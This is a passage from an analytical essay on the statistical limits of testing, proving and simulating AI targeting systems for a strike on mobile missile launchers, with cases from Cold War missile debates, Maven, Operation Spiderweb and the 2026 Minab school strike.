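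With band edges at one failure in a million and one in 10,000, the formula raises the number of tests required for a strike on 100 launchers from 1,899 to roughly 15,000. The worst case is a system that misses about one launcher in 1,700, because it could pass thousands of tests but would still miss at least one launcher in about one strike in 18.

Strong evidence from outside the tests can have the opposite effect. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that the testers can justify a 90 per cent belief that a program contains no faults. By the same pessimistic method, only 32 clean tests then give a 95 per cent chance that the next 100 runs will succeed. Nearly all of that assurance comes from the prior belief, which guaranteed a 90 per cent chance before any test. But a single failure would show that the program has a fault. The guaranteed chance would then drop to zero, however many successes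 followed, unless the testers had stated something more about how often the program might fail.

Such a belief might be reasonable for a short program that converts map coordinates, but not for a detector, because even its developers expect it to miss some launchers.

### Too many successes

Testers can also wrongly assume that their tests are independent. If they photograph 59 hidden trucks 100 times each, they have 5,900 photographs, enough to show a detection rate of 99.95 per cent if each photograph counts as an independent test. But if the system finds a particular truck in either all of its photographs or none, they have run only 59 independent tests. These support a claim of only 95 per cent, and at that rate the chance of finding all of 100 launchers is about 0.6 per cent.

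Even slight doubt about whether tests are independent can matter a great deal. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, taken from the assessment of the protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. Salako and Zhao imagined assessors who were 5 per cent confident that successes and failures came in clusters. As tests without failure accumulated, the assessors' conservative confidence that the system met the target rose, peaked and then fell towards zero.

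Even a good system should fail occasionally, so a very long run of passes is a reason to suspect the tests. They may all be easy in the same way, or whoever marks them may be overlooking failures. In the extreme case, where every test repeats the first, a system slightly less reliable than required has a 99.99 per cent chance of passing all of them, however many there are.

The confidence falls to zero only because the method assumes the worst at every point. Preliminary results by Salako and Zhao suggest the effect is much smaller if assessors have grounds to think the software might be fault-free. Their result still gives testers a reason to spend money on new kinds of hiding place before buying more photographs of the old ones.

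Successful tests, however many, do not show how well a system will find kinds of target that the tests left out. Littlewood and Strigini noted that nobody knew how to use reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another. In a hypothetical case, an opponent keeps 98 launchers in places like those on the test range and two in road tunnels, where the system has an even chance of finding each. Even if the system is certain to find the other 98, its chance of finding all 100 is 25 per cent, however many tests it passes on the range.

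### One fault behind every miss

A shared fault, which engineers call a common-cause failure, limits a strike in the same way as it limits missile defence. If there is a 2 per cent chance that one hidden flaw ruins the whole strike, the chance of success cannot exceed 98 per cent. An attacker who still wants a 95 per cent chance of success then needs a success rate of about 99.97 per cent on each launcher, which raises the number of tests without a failure from 5,840 to about 9,600. If the chance of a shared flaw is more than 5 per cent, no amount of testing on individual launchers is enough to reach 95 per cent.

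The 2 per cent figure is very hard to establish. A flaw that appears only in a real strike will not appear in range tests, so each trial would have to be an entire strike. Under the zero-failure rule, ruling out a 2 per cent chance of such a flaw would take 149 strikes, all successful.

Shared faults do happen in strategic weapons. Ernest Fitzgerald, a US Air Force official, described one case in a memoir that The New York Review of Books quoted in 1980. At a Pentagon meeting in January 1967, the director of the Minuteman II missile programme admitted that about 40 per cent of the new missiles were out of action. Further questioning traced this to failures in their guidance systems. Independent breakdowns are very unlikely to have disabled so many new missiles at once.

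Having separate teams build several systems and combining their answers is an obvious remedy, but it helps less than it would if the systems failed independently. Butler and Finelli considered three programs whose majority answer is used, each of which fails once in a million runs. If the failures were independent, two programs would be wrong together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explained that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

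Testers also cannot easily show that a particular set of programs fails independently. Butler and Finelli gave the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

Two launcher detectors trained on similar photographs would probably share blind spots too. If each misses one launcher in 50 and the misses are independent, both miss the same launcher once in 2,500 times. If half of each detector's misses are trucks under a netting that defeats both, they miss the same launcher at least once in 100 times. (These figures are invented.)

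### Missiles that nobody had fired over the Pole

The superpowers faced all of these problems with their nuclear missiles, and ran far fewer than 5,840 tests. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) reported that the United States typically flew a new type of intercontinental missile 25 to 30 times early in its deployment and then five to ten times a year. Each missile often cost more than $10 million. Thirty successes in a row would show only that the missile was at least about 90 per cent reliable, although engineers also spent months analysing how the components had behaved on each flight.

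The US Air Force tried hard to make its missile tests realistic. It picked missiles at random from their silos and counted any that did not come to alert as failures. It sent the rest to California, replaced their nuclear warheads with instruments, and had randomly chosen crews fire them at Kwajalein atoll. But the missiles flew west instead of over the Pole, and the air over Kwajalein is among the calmest in the world. Most Soviet test flights covered 6,500 kilometres, whereas many wartime flights would have covered nearly 10,000.

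Nobody had tested a mass attack. To destroy the 1,000 US Minuteman silos, Soviet planners would have aimed two warheads at each. The first explosions would have produced radiation, violent winds and debris that could destroy or deflect later warheads. No one had measured this effect, known as fratricide. No silo had been exposed to a nuclear explosion, and there were few measurements at the pressures needed to break one.

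Bunn and Tsipis paid particular attention to bias, the distance between the target and the average point where the warheads land. Random errors largely cancel out over 2,000 warheads, but an error they all share, such as a wrong figure for gravity along the route, does not. For such an error, the attack is "only a single trial". They calculated what share of the silos the attack would destroy under progressively less favourable assumptions.

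| Assumptions, each added to those above | No bias | Bias of about 280 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Every missile works | 86% | 63% |
| Three missiles in four work | 72% | 50% |
| Light fratricide | 65% | 45% |
| Accuracy, reliability, yield and silo strength all turn out badly | 45% | 31% |

One analysis concluded that a Soviet planner could not be reasonably confident of destroying much more than half of the American missile silos. American fears of a "window of vulnerability", a period when a Soviet first strike might succeed, had rested on a calculation that put the share destroyed near 90 per cent.

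The physicist Richard Garwin, a former presidential science adviser, had already gone further in The New York Review of Books. He said that the bias changed each time engineers fired a new model of missile, or an old one over a slightly different range, and that nobody had ever calculated the change beforehand. Engineers removed the bias by adjusting the instruments after test shots, but in a war the missiles would be flying over the Pole for the first time, with no earlier shots there to guide the adjustment. Anderson (1981), of the University of Minnesota, also examined the possibility of inaccurate missiles in *First strike*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to its abstract, he feared that the US administration would rely on intuition and ideology instead of technical assessment. The issue entered the argument over basing the new MX missile late, and Holland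 and Hoover date the real debate to 1981 and 1982.

Colonel Alan MacLaren replied for the Pentagon that gravity and the atmosphere could not be neglected, but were "unimportant if we have done our homework right". He had a reasonable case, since satellites had mapped the gravity field over the Pole fairly precisely. Bunn and Tsipis accepted that peacetime testing should remove the most important biases in the guidance system itself, and that a bias under about 100 metres made almost no difference, because a half-megaton warhead would destroy a silo from 300 metres away. The engineers therefore had to keep the bias small, but did not have to predict it exactly. They could support the claim that it was small with physics and measurements of components, but not with a flight over the wartime route.

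In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie suggested why the two sides sounded so different. He thought the people most confident in a technology are those who are committed to it but do not produce the test data. The people who produce the data know its weaknesses, and outsiders who oppose the programme look for them. If he is right, the staff who would brief a president on an AI system may be surer of it than the engineers who tested it.

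The critics did not have to show that the bias was large, and did not do so, because a planner considering a first strike needs evidence that it will work, and only a war could have provided it. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) likewise calls the outcome of a Soviet attack "highly uncertain" and doubts that the theoretical capability could have brought Moscow any political gain. Leitenberg (2026) still lists reliability, accuracy, bias and fratricide among the constraints on counterforce.

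But this uncertainty could shrink as missiles improved. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that if Soviet missiles became twice as accurate, an attack would destroy more than 80 per cent of the silos even with some fratricide and bad luck. A weapon that performs much better than it needs to can succeed despite errors that nobody has measured.

Developers of a launcher-finding system cannot easily build in the same kind of safety margin. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that over-engineering works when a designer can identify a stress, such as the load on a bridge, and build for more of it. Software usually has no comparable measure of stress. Developers can require sharper images than the detector needs, but a sharper image of a tunnel entrance will not show the truck inside.

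### What a proof can replace

Testing checks a sample of inputs, while a mathematical proof can cover all of them. In formal verification, engineers state precisely what a program must do and prove that the code does it for every permitted input, usually with a computer checking each step. The proof then replaces the number of successful tests as evidence that the code meets that requirement.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for some small, well-understood problems, but that they could not yet do so for any. That is no longer true, because engineers have since spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. AI has now greatly reduced the labor such work takes.

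Proofs that take little effort would be valuable in a targeting system. Developers could prove that a damaged image file cannot crash the program, that the program never swaps latitude and longitude, and that no target reaches the strike list without a recorded human approval. The faults these proofs rule out could affect every target at once, and tests on individual launchers might never trigger them. A proof could also justify a strong prior belief that a component is fault-free, and a few dozen clean tests may then be enough.

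Littlewood and Strigini had a more basic objection to proof, which lower costs do not remove. A proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and that description may not match the real world. To prove that a detector finds every launcher, its developers would need a mathematical definition of which photographs contain one, including those in which the crew has hidden it well. Nobody has such a definition, which is why developers train detectors on examples. They could prove that the computer carries out the detector's calculations correctly, but the detector could still be wrong about whether a photograph contains a launcher.

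Suppose the 2 per cent chance of a shared flaw is made up of a 1 per cent chance of a software bug and a 1 per cent chance of camouflage the developers have never seen. A perfect proof of the code rules out the bug and raises the highest possible chance of success from 98 to 99 per cent. The remaining 1 per cent depends on where the opponent has put the launchers and how the crews have hidden them, so no proof of the code can reduce it.

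## Using stand-in targets and the results of past strikes

Only evidence about the opponent's own launchers can reduce that last 1 per cent, and such evidence is scarce. Loss and Johnson (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, point out that pictures of commercial trucks are abundant, while pictures known to show a mobile missile launcher are few and may not include every model. A detector trained on these pictures will tend to mistake launchers for trucks. In a hypothetical training set of 9,900 trucks and 100 launchers, a program that calls everything a truck is right 99 per cent of the time.

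Developers can penalise missed launchers more heavily during training, or add artificial pictures of launchers. Either change will probably make the program mark more trucks as launchers, as Loss and Johnson warn about the artificial pictures. Suppose the retrained program finds 99 of a country's 100 launchers and wrongly marks 1 per cent of its 100,000 large trucks. Its list then has 1,099 entries, of which about one in eleven is a launcher.

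Loss and Johnson concluded that AI could not make up for poor data and that a splendid first strike would stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. Their claim that AI could not learn rich concepts from a few examples is now weaker, because a model already trained on millions of general images can learn to recognise a new vehicle from far fewer pictures than in 2019. This helps developers more than testers, who still need pictures with known launcher locations.

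### Four substitutes for the real target

A parade shows a missile launcher at a known time and place, often from several angles. Developers can measure its length, axle spacing and launch tube shape, which stay the same when the launcher is on a forest road. But a launcher on parade is clean, uncovered and in a row of identical vehicles, so a program trained on parade images may learn to recognise the row instead of the launcher. Paraded weapons may also be fake. After North Korea paraded its KN-08 missiles in April 2012, the German engineers Markus Schiller and Robert Schmucker concluded that they were mock-ups. Museum pieces are usually genuine, but they are old and may lack equipment. Their engines are also cold, which makes them nearly useless for training a program to recognise launchers by their heat.

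An operational test would use the military's own vehicles as stand-ins. They are the only stand-ins that testers can track exactly at every moment and whose crews they can order to hide. But the trucks will differ from the opponent's in shape and heat, and their crews will have different habits. The United States has never deployed a road-mobile intercontinental missile, so American crews would be imitating a kind of unit that their own forces have never had.

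Old satellite pictures of the opponent's bases show the right vehicle in the right country, but they include only launchers that analysts found, mostly where they already knew to look. A change of sensor can also make test results from these pictures unreliable. Air Force Times recounts that in 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental targeting program that was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while rating its own confidence at 90 per cent. According to Defense One's original report, developers had trained it on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant, then gave it pictures of several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

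Developers make synthetic images by computer, either by altering real photographs or by drawing a three-dimensional model of the launcher against different backgrounds. The images cost little to make, developers always know the right answer, and they can change one thing at a time, such as the depth of snow. The launcher's shape will match the real one if the model is accurate. However, the images will show only the camouflage that developers thought of, and the program may learn traces of the drawing software that no real photograph contains.

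Testers can check synthetic images against the few real ones they have. In the invented test set, the detector found 24 of the 40 launchers photographed in real snow, or 60 per cent. If it finds 920 of 1,000 synthetic launchers in synthetic snow, the synthetic images are much easier than the real ones, and the testers should not report the 92 per cent as a forecast. They may still learn from how the score changes. If it falls to 70 per cent when they double the depth of the synthetic snow, deeper real snow probably makes launchers harder to detect too. If a kind of netting appears only in the synthetic images, the testers have no real photographs to check them against.

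### The photographs developers never see

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational tests of systems that contain AI. It divides the data into four sets. Developers use the training set to build the model, and nobody may use it to judge operational performance. Developers use the validation set, which comes from the same population, to adjust settings. (This is a narrower meaning of "validation" than the one used so far.) Developers and testers share a third set for measuring the finished model, so that both score the same thing. Testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves.

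No item in the independent set may appear in any of the other sets. The independent set must represent real operations, use existing planning scenarios and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. It may contain real data, synthetic data or both, but test plans must clearly distinguish the two. It must take account of the kinds of examples in the training data and include new kinds, to show how the system performs when conditions change. A "trusted agent" helps the test organisations maintain the test data, and the independent set should grow more comprehensive over time. Testers also get access to the developers' training data, which they need to determine which examples would be new.

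The secrecy matters because developers who know the test photographs can tune a program to them, even without meaning to. But secrecy gives less protection as the photographs are reused. Suppose developers submit 20 versions of a detector, each able to find 90 per cent of launchers overall, and the testers score them all on the same 100 secret photographs. If the versions make their mistakes independently, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one will score 95 or better by luck. If the developers then pick that version, its score overstates how well it will do, although they never saw a photograph. Testers can prevent this by reporting only pass or fail, limiting the number of attempts, or keeping a final batch of photographs for the version that will go into service.

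The rule against sharing items between the training and test sets still allows near-duplicates, such as two photographs of the same truck taken a minute apart. If the developers trained on one and the testers kept the other, the detector may pass by recognizing that particular truck. For a rare target, testers would do better to put each vehicle, base and season entirely in one set or the other, although this leaves fewer examples in each.

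When real photographs of targets are scarce, setting some aside for testing leaves few for training. Suppose an intelligence agency has 60 confirmed photographs of launchers in the field, each of a different vehicle. If the testers keep 30, a perfect score supports a claim of about 90 per cent reliability, by the zero-failure rule. If they keep all 60, it supports about 95 per cent, but the developers must build the detector entirely from stand-ins. The developers could instead train on 50 photographs, test on the other ten, and repeat this six times until every photograph has served as a test. This uses every photograph for both training and testing, but it tests six slightly different detectors, none of them exactly the one that will go into service, and leaves no test photographs hidden from the developers. All these arrangements fall far short of the roughly 5,840 tests without a failure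 that a disarming strike on 100 launchers would require.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, and explicitly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. This leaves a large gap, because its rules cover a launcher detector but not the language models now used alongside detectors in US targeting.

### The museum bombers and Operation Spiderweb

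On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service (SBU) launched 117 small drones at Russian air bases from lorries parked nearby. Ukrainian and Western media reported that developers had trained recognition software on Soviet-built bombers in an aviation museum at Poltava, so that the drones could pick out an aircraft's weak points. The museum holds the Tu-95 and Tu-22M3, two of the types attacked, and the SBU said that operators and AI shared control, with the software continuing the mission when a drone lost its signal. These details make the reports plausible, but the SBU has not published how many hits depended on the software or how often it erred. The released videos show drones approaching aircraft, though an operator could have been steering them. The operation is therefore much stronger evidence that the drones worked than that training on museum aircraft helped.

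The SBU, Ukraine's security service, claimed that its drones had hit 41 aircraft. A few days later, two US officials told Reuters that the drones had hit as many as 20 and destroyed about ten. Commercial satellite images also suggested that about a dozen were destroyed or badly damaged, while Russia's deputy foreign minister said that the aircraft were damaged and would be repaired. Some of the gap comes from what each side counted, since a drone can hit an aircraft without putting it beyond repair, and satellite images do not show small holes. But the Ukrainian count of hits was still about twice the American one, even though the aircraft were very large, parked in the open, and filmed by the attackers.

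Parked bombers are close to the best case for stand-in data because a bomber on an airfield has nearly the same outline as one in a museum. A Tu-95 is about 50 metres across and needs a long runway, so the attacker already knows the few places to search. Ukraine's small drones took off nearby, which left little time for the targeting information to go out of date. A mobile launcher is a harder target because its crew can choose among thousands of kilometres of road and cover the vehicle's outline. A disarming strike would also need to hit every target, whereas for Ukraine destroying ten bombers was a great success.

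### What Maven scored

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven, the main US targeting system, are now old. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

The 60 per cent figure depends partly on how many difficult pictures were in the test. In a hypothetical test where a fifth of the pictures were taken in bad conditions and Maven got 30 per cent of those right, it would need to get 67.5 per cent of the others right to score 60 per cent overall. If half the pictures were taken in bad conditions, the same software would score about 49 per cent.

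Developers have had more than two years to improve the models, so these figures are a poor guide to how Maven would perform today. The Pentagon and Palantir have declined to say how it performed in the war with Iran. The drop in performance in bad conditions will probably stay relevant for longer, because an opponent can choose to move when the weather is bad. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets his drones met, "because they are all still camouflaged". He considered it effective in large offensives against targets that were not hidden.

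### What a strike record leaves out

A strike produces information only about the place that somebody chose to hit, so even thousands of past strikes are a limited source of real examples. Suppose an opponent has 100 launchers, and a system lists 60 objects, of which 45 are launchers and 15 are fuel tankers. Aircraft hit all 60, and the pilots report 60 launchers destroyed, which goes into the record as 60 successes in 60 attempts. But a quarter of the strikes hit tankers, and the system missed 55 launchers, which will not appear in the record unless they fire. If developers then add the 60 pictures to the training set as launchers, they will train the detector to classify tankers as launchers.

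In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers. Coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) later found no indisputable proof that fixed-wing aircraft had destroyed any. It suggests that the aircrews had mostly hit decoys, tanker trucks and other objects that looked like launchers to infrared and radar sensors. *Attacking the Mobile Ballistic Missile Threat in the Post–Cold War Environment* (2006), by the US Air Force officer Robert Stanley, likewise says that the coalition never successfully deterred or interdicted the missiles. The hunt may still have disrupted the launch crews by forcing them to hide and hurry, even if it destroyed few or no launchers.

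The Kosovo war of 1999 left a better record, because NATO troops entered the province afterwards and investigators could inspect the sites. The US Defense Department announced its totals for destroyed military equipment as the bombing ended in June. In September NATO published a review that checked pilots' reports against other evidence, such as cockpit video and before-and-after images. In May 2000 Newsweek reported much lower numbers from a US Air Force team that had searched Kosovo for wrecks by helicopter and on foot.

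| Yugoslav equipment | Announced in June 1999 | NATO review, September 1999 | Ground search, as Newsweek reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | 450 | 389 | 20 |

NATO argued that Yugoslav forces had removed damaged equipment, so the count of wrecks in the last column is a minimum. NATO's own review may have counted too many, because a video of an explosion does not show whether the target was a tank. A developer using these strikes to train or score a detector would have to choose between 93 successes against tanks and 14. None of the three counts includes tanks that pilots never noticed.

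Officials also have reasons to prefer a favorable assessment. The US military assesses damage in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the strike hit and damaged its target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what the strike achieved. Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that after the US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, a third-stage assessment undermined President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's capabilities. The assessment angered the White House, and the DIA's director later lost his job. One of Cohen's sources said that senior leaders did not want a repeat in 2026. If that is right, an assessment is less likely to be written when it is likely to contain bad news.

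### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war with Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Staff had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were phoning parents to fetch their children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

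The school building had once been part of the neighboring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance for the school. The school had its own website. But the DIA's target database still listed the building as part of the base, and officers at US Central Command used that record to create their coordinates.

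At least one analyst had noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the record. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. A US official told the Associated Press that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

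They did have reason to distrust the record. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". Analysts had not been able to update everything before the strikes began. US procedure also includes target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but according to The Decoder, it is unclear whether anyone started it. The Pentagon's no-strike lists were another possible safeguard, but Wes Bryant, a former official in its civilian-protection office, told the Associated Press that they were well known to be out of date. He said work on updating them stopped after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office.

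### How outsiders established what happened

Trump said in March that Iran had hit the school. Investigators outside government could not visit the site, and Iran had shut down the internet, but they had enough evidence to test his claim. Iran's Mehr news agency released a video of a cruise missile hitting the base while smoke rose from the direction of the school. The investigative group Bellingcat worked out where the camera had been pointing and identified the missile as an American Tomahawk. Munitions experts who examined pictures for NBC News and CNN found the fragments consistent with a Tomahawk, according to Just Security, and only the United States was known to be using Tomahawks in the war. The video shows a strike on the base next door, so outsiders had to infer who hit the school. Their inference was good, and the military's own preliminary inquiry reached the same conclusion,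 as The Intercept (*Pentagon Report*, 2026) and other outlets reported in March. The number of weapons that hit the school remains uncertain.

The US military knew much of this early. According to Cohen's sources, the first two stages of its damage assessment were finished within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. Nobody had ordered the third stage by early July. One US official told Cohen that a separate investigation was meant to replace it. The investigating officer submitted findings to Central Command in April, but other sources said the command had "locked down" what the interviews revealed, including material that could have helped commanders avoid the same mistake as they continued to choose targets.

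A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). It rejected the possibility that the school was hit by accident in an attack on the base. This fits the American account, in which the missile went where its planners sent it, based on an outdated record. The two sides disagree about blame, however. The mission said that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", and the State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

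As of mid-October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its investigation. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. According to the same account, the investigation was nearly finished and blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI.

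### What AI did, and what it might have caught

That last phrase is the closest thing to an official finding on AI's role, and it is second-hand. Former military officials had told the news site Semafor in March that humans were to blame because they had fed old data into Maven. Reports disagree on what the software did. The Decoder says that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. Investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs had caused the error.

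These accounts could all be true. Software may have ranked a site that was already in the database, and a hurried officer may have taken its place on the list as a sign that somebody had checked it. But it is not publicly known whether any AI tool put the school on the list, moved it up, or was used at a stage where it could have flagged it as doubtful. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and they were still waiting for an official explanation later that month.

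A test of image recognition alone would probably have missed the fault, because a detector that labelled the picture "building" would have been right. The error was in the record of what the building was used for. Testers often take their ground truth from the same records. Suppose a database lists 1,000 military sites, but 20 of them have since become civilian buildings. A program that always repeats the database's answer would score 100 per cent if testers marked it against the database, but its real score would be 98 per cent, and it would put those 20 civilian buildings on a target list.

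Testing the whole system would have been more likely to catch the error, which is why the US manual requires testers to evaluate a model together with the other components and the people who use it. Testers could plant records they know to be wrong and count how many the staff and software catch before approval. They could also recheck a random sample of the target list. If 20 of 1,000 records are out of date, a sample of 150 has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The recheck must use fresh sources, and for Minab the school's own website would have been enough. At an hour per site, 25 analysts could recheck all 1,000 records in a 40-hour week.

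AI could do some of this checking. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. This would work well for schools, which make their locations public so that parents can find them. It would help much less with a surprise attack on missile launchers in their garrisons, though such an attack would also depend on a database of fixed sites. If a missile unit had moved to a new garrison since the last update, the database would still list the old one, and no public map would show the new one.

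## What simulation can and cannot establish

Stand-in trucks and records of old strikes cannot show how a whole disarming strike would go, so planners would have to simulate it. They could write a program that models the satellites, weather, roads and launch crews, run the attack thousands of times with random variations, and count how often it destroys every launcher. That count is useful only if the program behaves like the real world, so someone has to test the simulation too.

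### From a stated use to accreditation

The US Department of Defense has rules for any simulation whose results replace live data in an operational test. They are in *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), a companion to the department's manual on testing AI.

Testers begin by writing down what the simulation is for and how much error they will accept. For example, they might need it to estimate, to within three percentage points, the share of launchers that a search finds in peacetime garrisons. They set the limit beforehand because they might later be tempted to accept whatever error they found. They then use the simulation to predict the result of a live trial. If it predicts that the system will find 95 per cent of the trucks hidden in mock garrisons, and the system finds 88 of the 100 that crews hide, the error is seven percentage points, which exceeds the limit.

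The prediction was seven points too high, so the developers look for the cause. Suppose they find that every simulated picture arrived on time, while some of the real ones arrived late. They add the delay, and the simulation now gives 88 per cent.

This agreement does not yet show that the simulation is accurate, because the developers adjusted the program until it agreed. Under the manual, testers cannot validate a simulation with data that developers used to create, fit or train it, so they need a second, larger trial. With 100 trucks, luck could easily move the result by six points either way, and about 450 are needed to confirm accuracy to within three points. If the second trial also matches, the military's operational test agency can accredit the simulation, which means officially allowing its use for one stated purpose.

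The manual allows a simulation to be accredited only after testers have validated it for the intended evaluation, in the part of the operating envelope where it will be used. Under this rule, the simulation in the example can be used only to estimate detection rates in peacetime garrisons. If a planner ran it for launchers scattered through forests in a crisis, it would produce a figure that looked just as precise, even though nobody had validated the simulation for those conditions.

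US law also limits reliance on simulation but does not rule it out. Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batches, until it has completed an initial operational test. An assessment based exclusively on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count as such a test. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) quoted an earlier version of the rule to support its view that simulation is no substitute for operational testing.

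The rule also covers missile defence, so the Pentagon could not mass-produce a shield of cheap interceptors on simulated results alone. But the word "exclusively" would allow a programme with a few live trials and many simulated ones, although the Pentagon's test director must report to Congress on whether the testing was adequate. This section of the statute governs production rather than use, so it would not stop a president from ordering a strike that had succeeded only in simulation. If the Pentagon puts a system into operation before the final production decision, the director must report as soon as practicable.

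### Seven points that more runs cannot remove

The relation between a simulation and the world can be written as a sum:

reality = model output + model error + noise

The model output is the simulation's prediction for a given set of conditions. Model error is the amount by which that prediction is consistently wrong, and noise is the random variation in a particular trial.

Before the developers corrected it, the invented simulation found 95 per cent of the trucks in 10,000 runs. The standard sampling error of that figure is the square root of 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.2 percentage points, and a million runs would cut it to 0.02 points. More runs would not reduce the simulation's seven-point overestimate, because every run repeats the same mistake about late pictures. In its manual, the Department of Defense distinguishes between statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as samples accumulate,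 and systematic uncertainty, which does not depend on the number of samples.

A difference of seven percentage points in the success rate matters a good deal here. Against 100 launchers, a 95 per cent success rate leaves an average of five launchers surviving, and an 88 per cent rate leaves 12.

Planners could reasonably subtract seven points from the simulation's prediction in the conditions of the live trial, but the correction is rough because 100 trucks only place the error between about one and 13 points. Halving that range would take 400 trucks. In other conditions planners don't know how much to subtract, because the error varies with the conditions and only live data can reveal its size. For example, the simulation might predict that the system will find 90 per cent of launchers dispersed in forests. The true rate would be 83 per cent if the error were the same there, but it could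 be 40 per cent if real crews hide better than simulated ones.

### Beyond the last live trial

Engineers routinely extrapolate from tests, often with good reason. In August 2026, Sandia National Laboratories reported its second and final full-scale crash test of a new truck for carrying nuclear weapons. *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026) describes how rockets drove the truck, loaded with mock weapons, down a track and into a barrier. The team will use the data to build a simulation of many other kinds of crash. Steel bends according to the same laws at every angle and speed, so engineers can learn a lot from a few well-measured crashes about ones nobody has staged. The team could also build the simulation from one test and check it against the other.

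The Pentagon's manual allows this sort of extrapolation from physical law or other well-established knowledge, provided that testers understand the simulation's limitations and quantify the uncertainty. It also allows them to break a simulation into parts and validate each one separately, along with all the connections between them. Validating the parts separately catches errors that cancel out in a test of the whole. In a hypothetical example, a simulation assumes that 80 per cent of launchers are visible from above and that the detector finds 90 per cent of the visible ones. In reality, 90 per cent are visible and the detector finds 80 per cent of them. Both give an overall detection rate of 72 per cent, so the simulation passes a live trial. The military then adds satellites until every launcher is visible. The simulation now predicts a detection rate of 90 per cent, but the real rate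 is 80 per cent.

Accredited simulations that are each correct alone can also produce errors when connected. One might report where a launcher was when the satellite photographed it, while another treats that as the launcher's position when the missile arrives. The combined simulation would then record hits on launchers that had already driven away.

The manual's language is much more cautious when there are no live data for comparison. Testers may examine how the results change across conditions, compare the simulation with a more detailed one, or ask experts, to learn "what, if any, information" the simulation can provide. They must discuss the results in light of its limitations, and the lack of data may sometimes rule out accreditation. For a disarming strike, the relevant case is an attack on an alerted nuclear power, for which there are no live data. An honest tester would probably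 refuse to accredit a simulation for predicting the outcome, though the rule leaves this to judgement and the test director can approve exceptions.

### What a thousand explosions provide

Nuclear weapons are the strongest case for trusting simulation where full tests have stopped. The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test in 1992. NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, still plans to sustain them without underground explosions, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024). Scientists use simulation instead, as part of a programme called stockpile stewardship.

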